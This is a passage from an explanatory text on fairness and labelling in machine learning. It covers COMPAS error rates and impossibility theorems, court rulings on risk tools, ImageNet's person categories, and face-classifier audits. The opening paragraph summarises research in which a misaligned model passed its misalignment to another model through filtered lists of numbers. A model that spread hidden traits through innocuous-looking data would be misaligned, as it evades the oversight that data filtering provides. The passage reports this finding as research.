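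Tracing is also harder when no single example looks wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers and removed every list containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned.

Clean data can be defined as whatever the file would have contained without the attacker. Applying this definition requires a record of where the data came from but no judgement about their content, and it counts both the St George's gradings and Oakland's drug arrests as clean. Defining clean data as correctly labelled data would exclude those gradings, but somebody must then decide which labels are correct. That is easy for a handwritten 3 labelled as a 7. It is harder even for X-rays. When Kulkarni and colleagues prepared their two outside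 collections, they had to decide what to do with images originally labelled "uncertain", and they counted them as healthy.

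## The COMPAS score and conflicting definitions of fairness

People can agree on which labels are correct and still disagree about whether a model is fair. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high risk score. The developer replied that a medium or high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, and the same data supported both claims.

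### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe, now called equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a judge sees a bar chart that scores the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. A separate part of the report covers needs such as housing and drug treatment.

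The information comes from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe keeps the formula secret but says the risk scores depend mostly on criminal history and, to a limited extent, on facts such as drug use and criminal associates. None of the questions is about race. Researchers have described the tool as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of these are used only in the needs assessment, not in the risk score.

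A COMPAS score ranks a defendant against a comparison group divided into tenths, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

At first only probation and parole departments used risk tools. Courts now also use them for bail and sentencing, and by 2016 Kentucky was among the states that required judges to consider a risk assessment before passing sentence.

### ProPublica's analysis

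The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compares two of these people. An 18-year-old woman who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle got a high score but faced no new charges. A man with earlier convictions for armed robbery got a low score, then broke into a warehouse and went to prison for eight years.

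To count such errors, the reporters selected 7,214 people whom the county had scored before trial and who, as they believed, had two years of later records. They explain the method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Scores of 5 to 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, counted as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years counted as reoffending. (As in the police forecasts, arrests stood in for crimes.)

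In the table, the base rate is the share of a group that reoffended. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the score flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it missed. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
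| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Some critics objected to counting a medium score as a prediction of reoffending. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later behaviour. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the comparison leaves out other information that COMPAS uses.

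*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the dataset. ProPublica had left out non-reoffenders with less than two years of records but kept reoffenders from the same period. This raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

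Northpointe focused on the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag indicated a similar risk for both groups. If anything, it slightly understated the recorded risk for Black defendants. Other critics of ProPublica tested whether COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group, and found that it was.

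The two sides divided the same false alarms by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 false alarms among Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Dividing them by the 2,174 Black defendants the score flagged gives 37%, slightly below the 41% for white defendants.

Northpointe's defence does not hold for every group. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data and found that COMPAS overpredicted reoffending by Hispanic defendants. It also found that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

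### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who reoffend is *pN*, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

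FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 65% and a false negative rate of 35% in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, the base rate is 50%. The score correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 175 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 35%. In group B, the base rate is 40%. The score correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 23.3%.

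A developer could equalise these rates, but only by giving up something else. Wrongly flagging 210 people in group B instead of 140 would raise its false positive rate to 35%, but only 55% of the group's flags would then be correct, compared with 65% in group A. Alternatively, the developer could lower group A's rate to 23.3% and keep 65% of its flags correct, but the score would then miss 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

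With COMPAS, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which multiplied the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants multiplied the ratio by 0.85. The product is 1.91, the ratio ProPublica found.

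The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the score produces no false positives, since both false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities and have no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend in each group.
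- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do not. Then

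p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, prediction is perfect. Otherwise p/(1 − p) must equal y/(1 − x), and since that number is the same for both groups, their base rates must be equal too.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. This result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the definitions over the others.

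The effect of unequal error rates depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives defendants with high scores the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. With COMPAS's error rates and a range of one to three years, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a high score led to help instead, the errors would mainly harm reoffenders who received low scores, and COMPAS gave low scores to a larger share of white reoffenders than Black reoffenders.

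### Choosing the threshold

When a court turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that a defendant will reoffend, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and not flagging them has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

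q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80%. Few defendants would exceed it, since only 61.2% of men with high COMPAS scores reoffended. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. These ratios lower the threshold to 28% and about 6%, respectively. At 6%, a court would flag even the average defendant whom COMPAS rated low risk, since about 31% of that category reoffended in ProPublica's data.

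Crime statistics can help estimate the harm a released defendant might do, but they cannot determine how much that harm should weigh against imprisoning someone who would not have committed a crime if released.

The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a similar argument about science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements, since accepting hypotheses is part of their job.

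Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act. Jeffrey pointed out that the same finding may serve several purposes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit every user. For example, a vaccine safe enough for animals may not be safe enough for children. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.7 is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that being 70% confident of something involves accepting any further hypothesis.

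Jeffrey's division of labour suits courts well, because it leaves the threshold to a judge, who has to answer for the decision. But COMPAS does not follow it. Judges receive ranks and labels such as "high", and calling a risk high implies a view about how much risk is too much. Rudner's point also applies to other parts of the developer's work, such as deciding whether to predict any new arrest or only a violent one, and over what period. Even a developer who reports only probabilities has to choose between calibration and balance, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not depend on a threshold.

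### What each definition assumes about the world

Definitions of fairness also depend on beliefs that the data cannot confirm. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements used to represent them. For example, a decision-maker might use a family history of crime as a measure of a person's own propensity to commit it.

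One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the real qualities. It supports individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat people with similar measurements similarly. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the relevant qualities and that any difference in the measurements comes from bias. It supports methods that give groups similar results, such as the four-fifths rule.

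A method can do harm when its assumption is false. If the groups really differ, giving them equal results disadvantages members of the better qualified group. If the measurements are biased, treating people according to their measurements passes on the bias. Some people accept that the groups differ now but still favour equal results, because they think the causes of the difference, such as bad schools, should not count against anyone. Friedler and colleagues treat this as a second reading of "we're all equal", since it leads to the same mathematics.

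ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about fairness, but both assumed that arrest records showed who had reoffended. In the worked example, suppose that half of each group reoffends but police never catch a fifth of group B's reoffenders, so its recorded base rate is 40%. If the score flags those 100 uncaught people as often as it flags the reoffenders who were caught, 65 of its 140 apparent false positives in group B did reoffend. The true predictive value is then 81% in group B and 65% in group A, and the true false positive rates are 15% and 35%. The score would pass Northpointe's test according to the arrest records but be biased against group A by both sides' measures.

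Legal scholars disagree about what unequal error rates show. Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that they are a poor measure of unfairness because they follow from unequal base rates. To equalise them, a court would have to treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. She sees prediction itself as the deeper problem, because any forecast based on an unequal past projects that inequality into the future. Judges who rely on their own experience also project past inequality, though less visibly, and reviews of the research have mostly found that they predict reoffending less accurately than statistical tools do. Mayson would avoid predicting events for which the arrest records are racially distorted, and would respond to high risk with support instead of detention where possible.

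Deborah Hellman disagrees in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness is mainly about how the judge acts. Hellman looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives because it reflects how a decision-maker has weighed one harm against the other. If that balance is worse for one group, the decision-maker may be giving its members' interests less weight. Hellman treats the difference as a reason for suspicion rather than proof of unfairness.

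In ProPublica's data, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5. Among white defendants it produced 349 and 461, a ratio of 0.76. COMPAS looks suspicious when judged by this ratio. The worked example does not, because each group has as many false positives as false negatives (175 of each in group A and 140 of each in group B), even though the false positive rates differ between the groups.

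But a judge can value both groups' interests equally and still produce unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives. Under a single threshold, the group with more people above it will usually have the higher ratio. That supports Mayson if the risk estimates are equally accurate for both groups, but estimates based on arrest records may not be. Hellman and Mayson agree that making the ratios equal is not a solution in itself. Hellman would prefer more accurate predictions, which reduce both kinds of error, and argues that American law gives developers more freedom to use race for this purpose than they usually assume.

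### Loomis and the secret formula

The Wisconsin case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The report containing the scores included a warning not to use them to decide on prison or the length of a sentence. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

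Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than an individual, and that it took gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, such as the number of earlier arrests, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The court also accepted that including gender made the scores more accurate. The Broward figures support this, since a high score there overstated women's risk compared with men's.

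The court's answer on secrecy is less convincing. A defendant can confirm that the report correctly lists 12 earlier arrests and still not know how much those arrests raised the score, or whether they should have. The court also had no Wisconsin validation study to rely on, because the state had not yet completed one. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory, while two California studies had reached different conclusions.

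The court allowed judges to use COMPAS but required every report that includes it to warn them in writing that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, and that the tool needs regular monitoring and updating. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), they must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

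These limits are hard to apply. Loomis's judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, but the sentence stood because the judge said it would have been the same without them. A defendant can rarely disprove such a statement. Judges also can't use the warning about race to correct for the problem, because it does not indicate how large the error might be or in which of the competing senses the tool might be unfair.

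### Ewert and untested tools

Canada's Supreme Court put more of the burden on the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Such tools can affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole.

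In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert under an ordinary statute, which requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The service had known for years about concerns over cultural bias and could have researched them, but had done nothing. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only the accuracy of records, such as test scores, and not the validity of the tests themselves.

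Ewert lost the constitutional claims. To prove unequal treatment, Ewert needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and the trial had produced none. The research the service had failed to do might have supplied it. Under the statute, however, the court did not need to know which way the tools erred to fault the service for failing to test them. In Wisconsin, the lack of local validation had led only to a warning.

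The constitutional question arose again in a case about the Custody Rating Scale, which the same service uses to set prisoners' security levels. Aileen Michel and other women sought to bring a class action, alleging that the service overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous women. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to let the class action proceed. But Law360's *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive involving Indigenous women inmates* reports that the court allowed Michel to rewrite the claim to allege systemic discrimination and to apply again. According to Canadian Lawyer, the central issue was whether using a flawed tool can violate the constitution without proof that it harmed a particular prisoner. Michel argued that the discrimination exists in the aggregate, whatever happened in any individual case.

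## The labels for people in ImageNet

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute accepted the category they were counting, people arrested again within two years, but with ImageNet the categories themselves were the problem. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs introduced in 2009, did much to make modern image recognition possible. Of its 21,841 categories, 2,832 were for people. Many were jobs or sports, but others were insults or traits that no photograph can show.

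### From a dictionary to a dataset

ImageNet's classification scheme came from WordNet, a database of English that researchers at Princeton University developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019), several of whose authors belong to the team that maintains ImageNet, describes how ImageNet's creators turned WordNet's nouns into a dataset. They typed each noun into several image search engines, in more than one language. Search engines of the time were only about 10% accurate, so the creators paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. A worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. If enough workers agreed on a picture, it went into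 ImageNet.

This method works well for coffee tables, but the workers only checked pictures, and nobody asked them whether the category made sense. Yang and colleagues point out that people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows something, and that with so many candidates, a few are likely to be accepted. Search engines also favour the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, and workers agree that they look Bahamian, though a photograph often can't show where someone comes from.

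In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen made these categories widely known. Their essay *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a young man with a beer labelled "alcoholic" and a woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". Some of the inoffensive categories were odd too. ImageNet had separate ones for assistant professors and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled them.

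Much of the research that used ImageNet did not use these labels. It relied on a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### The maintainers' clean-up

ImageNet's maintainers were already reviewing the person categories. In 2009 the creators had removed those that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive or derogatory, but many slurs remained. In the new review, Yang and colleagues applied two tests.

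One question about ImageNet's labels for people was whether they might offend. Twelve graduate students from a single university department marked each label as safe, sensitive or offensive. Sensitive labels were those that could offend if applied inappropriately, and the instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "Woman" and "thief" as examples. Students in doubt had to reject the label.

The other test was whether people could picture the category. Online workers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers recommended keeping only categories with an average rating of at least 4.

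| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe (sensitive or offensive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

In March 2021 the maintainers announced that they had removed the rejected categories from the full dataset. (ImageNet (2021) gives the number as 2,702, but the study's figures add up to 2,674.)

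Both tests required judgement. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that how offensive a word seems depends on the context and on the race and gender of the person judging it, so twelve other students might have produced a different list. These students rejected "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" but accepted "vegetarian". The instructions treated labels based on sex as sensitive, but the students accepted "daughter" and "sister".

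The ratings for ease of picturing had a median of 2.60, so a cut-off of 4 removed most of the categories, including "bookworm" (3.77), but kept "cashier" (4.20). The researchers chose the cut-off after looking at the results and say others are free to change it. They admit the question measured something slightly different from what they needed. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5, perhaps because the raters thought of their own daughters, but a daughter looks like any other girl or woman.

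Testing a model would not have settled which categories to keep. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. But it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient objects. It scored only 40% on "bridegroom", mainly because WordNet has two almost identical entries for the word. A model can evidently predict a label very accurately even when the label makes no sense, much as the invented employer's model matched all of the panel's unfair decisions.

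Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the 158 categories that were left. These included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on a relationship that a picture can't show. The category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women. The students could not have caught this, because they had judged only the words.

Few developers seem to have used the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 downloadable models trained on some version of the full dataset, and only one was trained on the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were trained after it came out. Most of the others were trained on copies that still contained the rejected categories.

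### Why no scheme is neutral

The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removals as a first step but doubted that technical repairs would solve the deeper problem. In *Excavating AI*, they argue that nobody can build training data from a neutral or apolitical point of view.

The people who build a dataset have to choose which distinctions it records. UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, records each person's age, gender and race. It could have recorded whether they wore glasses, so the choice reflects what its creators thought worth knowing about a face.

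Someone also has to decide how to divide people into categories. UTKFace has five race categories: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". FairFace, another set of face photographs, has seven, including separate ones for Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces. The photographs don't show which scheme is right, but the choice affects how well a model appears to work. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of image generators, merged FairFace's seven categories into four. A classifier trained on FairFace then matched about 90% of the race labels in a separate set of photographs. Merging categories tends to raise the match rate, because confusing two groups no longer counts as a mistake once they share a label.

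Finally, some people fit none of the categories. Yang and colleagues had workers record the gender of people in ImageNet as "Male", "Female" or "Unsure". "Unsure" covered unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression. Workers used it most for newborn babies and scuba divers in masks, so the figures can't show how many of the people marked "Unsure" have a gender that is neither male nor female.

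Such choices ruined lives in South Africa under apartheid, when the government sorted people into four racial groups that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star use this as a central example in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), their book on how classification schemes shape society. Crawford and Paglen note that officials decided by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", a test so vague that they reclassified many people, some more than once. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives do not fit their official category, as when officials placed members of one family in different groups.

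The philosopher Ian Hacking added a further difficulty in the essay *Making Up People* (1986). Unlike apples, people respond to being classified. They may adopt a label, resist it or change how they live, until the category no longer describes the people it was made for. As an example of resistance, Crawford and Paglen cite a campaign by gay librarians and their allies, which in 1972 persuaded the US Library of Congress to stop filing books about gay people under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". A scheme for classifying people can therefore go out of date even if it once fitted them well, and ImageNet took its scheme from a dictionary begun decades earlier.

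### How far the argument goes

Some categories are hardly in dispute. Crawford and Paglen accept that "apple" seems fairly uncontroversial, and people with opposite politics will agree on whether a photograph shows a skier. Someone chose to include skiers, but very little depends on that choice. The argument shows that every scheme contains choices, but not how much each choice matters.

A scheme can also rest on value judgements and still be accurate. Yang and colleagues divided adults into age groups at 40 and 65, following American discrimination law. Lawmakers had reasons of policy for drawing a line at 40, but whether someone is over 40 is a matter of fact. A worker who guesses from a photograph may get it wrong, and a birth certificate would prove it. "Loser" is different, because anyone who applies the word makes a new value judgement each time. (Labels for whether somebody broke a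 rule are a harder case.)

Some classification schemes are better than others, even if none is neutral. The 158 remaining categories have faults, but they are plainly better than a list that includes racial slurs. A scheme's purpose also matters, as does whether people can correct their own entries. For example, a voluntary survey might use the apartheid government's racial categories to find out who still suffers from apartheid policies.

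Luccioni and Crawford conclude that labelling people's identities from images without their consent is inherently wrong, because it treats identity as fixed and visible. This conclusion is stronger than the general argument supports. Their reasoning is convincing for "kleptomaniac", and for "mother" when a picture only shows a woman holding a child, but less convincing for "skier", which mostly describes what someone is doing. Yang and colleagues suggest making the activity explicit in such labels, for example by replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball.

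### Gender Shades and later tests

Software that guesses gender from a face uses categories that many people reject, but it can still be more or less accurate. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products for *Gender Shades*, using official photographs they had collected of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

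| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper describes these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals only make sense if they are shares of each group.)

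Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of the errors. Photographs from some African parliaments were of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and comparable in resolution to the European ones. In that subset, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. Skin colour may not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

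The researchers compared people by skin type because appearance varies widely within a racial group and racial categories differ from country to country. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers split in the middle. The scale is itself skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its types can apply to people seen as white. For gender, the researchers used the labels "male" and "female", as the companies did, and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance. They called this view of gender reductionist. Even with these imperfect categories, they found a serious fault that the overall error rates had hidden.

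Later studies found similar disparities in software that recognises faces or estimates age or emotion, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Recent results vary greatly between systems. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% of those from the newer one, and DeepFace 32.5% and 58.5%. Random guessing would get 50% right. FairFace correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women in every race category. Generated faces have no gender apart from the one the researchers requested, so these figures may not apply to photographs of real people.

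Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested fairly small, downloadable models that answer questions about pictures. They used real photographs, including about 2,000 from FairFace. When the pictures were cropped tightly to the face, the standard models, which write an answer word by word, differed in accuracy between women and men by no more than 3.2 percentage points. Some diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its words in any order, did much worse. One of them, MMaDA-MixCoT, answered correctly for 91.9% of men and 68.5% of women. The gap almost disappeared when the pictures showed more of the background, which suggests that the model had been relying on clues outside the face.

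The best model agreed with FairFace's race labels 69.3% of the time. These labels record how annotators perceived each person, so a disagreement is not always a mistake by the model. But unclear labels do not explain all the disagreement, because two models built with the same training method and image-processing component made different errors. One called 84% of the Southeast Asian faces East Asian, while the other mostly called them Indian or White.

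*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which commercial services were consistently worse at classifying the gender of transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Better training data can't fix the second problem, because a program that can only answer "male" or "female" will always be wrong about a non-binary person.

### Measuring discrimination with disputed categories

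If people stopped recording race and gender, nobody could find errors like those that Buolamwini and Gebru reported. For the same reason, the Commission that investigated St George's wanted application forms to start asking about race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a dilemma in which systems that use racial categories reinforce a classification that is itself unfair, while systems that ignore race reproduce existing inequality.

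They propose using unsupervised learning, in which a program groups similar cases without being given labels. The program would look for patterns of segregation, such as who lives near whom, and produce "race-like" groups. Developers could then check how a system treats each group without using the official categories.

Hanna and colleagues (2019) reply in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that replacing existing racial categories with groups found by a program would be a grave error. They also note that Benthall and Haynes consider only segregation by place. This is a strong objection, because an audit based on where people live could miss an employer who rejects Black applicants living in mixed neighbourhoods.

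After critics showed that IBM's software often failed on darker-skinned faces, the company tried more detailed measurement. It published Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million Flickr photographs labelled by skin colour, age, gender, facial symmetry and skull shape. Crawford and Paglen compare this to the skull measurements that nineteenth-century scientists used to rank races, and point out that the dataset still allowed only two genders.

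Yang and colleagues checked how well ImageNet represented different groups. Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures. On average, only 6.2% of the images in a category had the label for dark skin, and the share was highest in categories that matched a stereotype, such as "rapper". (It was also high for "first lady", but because most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama.) The researchers decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, since a wrong one could distress the person shown. They planned instead to offer a tool that selects a balanced set of pictures. Withholding the labels protects the people in the photographs, but it prevents outsiders from using the labels to calculate a model's error rate for each group.

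A dataset published in November 2025 avoids some of these problems by asking people to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, received payment and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and could choose more than one region for the latter. Xiang and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, tested a range of models on the photographs and found that some performed worse on older people, a bias that they say nobody had documented before.

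Whether self-description is the right label depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether software misgenders people needs to know how they describe themselves. But if the question is whether employers turn people away for looking Black, how others see them may matter more, and a person's own account of their ancestry may not reveal how others see them.

Detailed categories also leave few examples in each group. The Sony dataset contains 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one extra mistake raises the error rate by 11 percentage points, so an auditor who wants reliable figures has to merge some groups.

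## Labels that say whether a rule was broken

A school that bans short skirts could train a model to enforce the ban in two ways. It could pay people to label the skirts in photographs as short or not short, and count every short one as a violation. Or it could show people the dress code and ask whether each outfit breaks it. The first way looks more objective, and it's often cheaper because many existing datasets already describe what pictures show. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two ways give different answers, even though the ban depends only on the length of the skirt.

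### The same features, judged two ways

The researchers invented four rules, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited online workers in the United States and Canada to judge them. One group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker marked any of the three. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that were their reasons. Each item got 20 judgements from each group.

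| Rule | Features that break it | Extra violations from the factual questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or pictures on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
| Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 |
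| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15–20 |

Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. The average gap regardless of direction was about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63.3% among meals whose features the first group had disagreed about. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the gaps would probably be smaller in a school where most outfits are plainly acceptable.

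Some of the gap may come from small errors adding up. A worker who wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time will produce a false violation for 14% of the items that have none of the three features. But this can't explain the whole gap, because in 11 of 12 cases the workers who read the rule also reported the individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the judgements of people who had read the rule. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more violations where people saw none. Their accuracy fell by as much as if 20–40% of the training labels had been corrupted at random, or 50–95% of the data discarded. For the forum comments, switching to labels from people who had read the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

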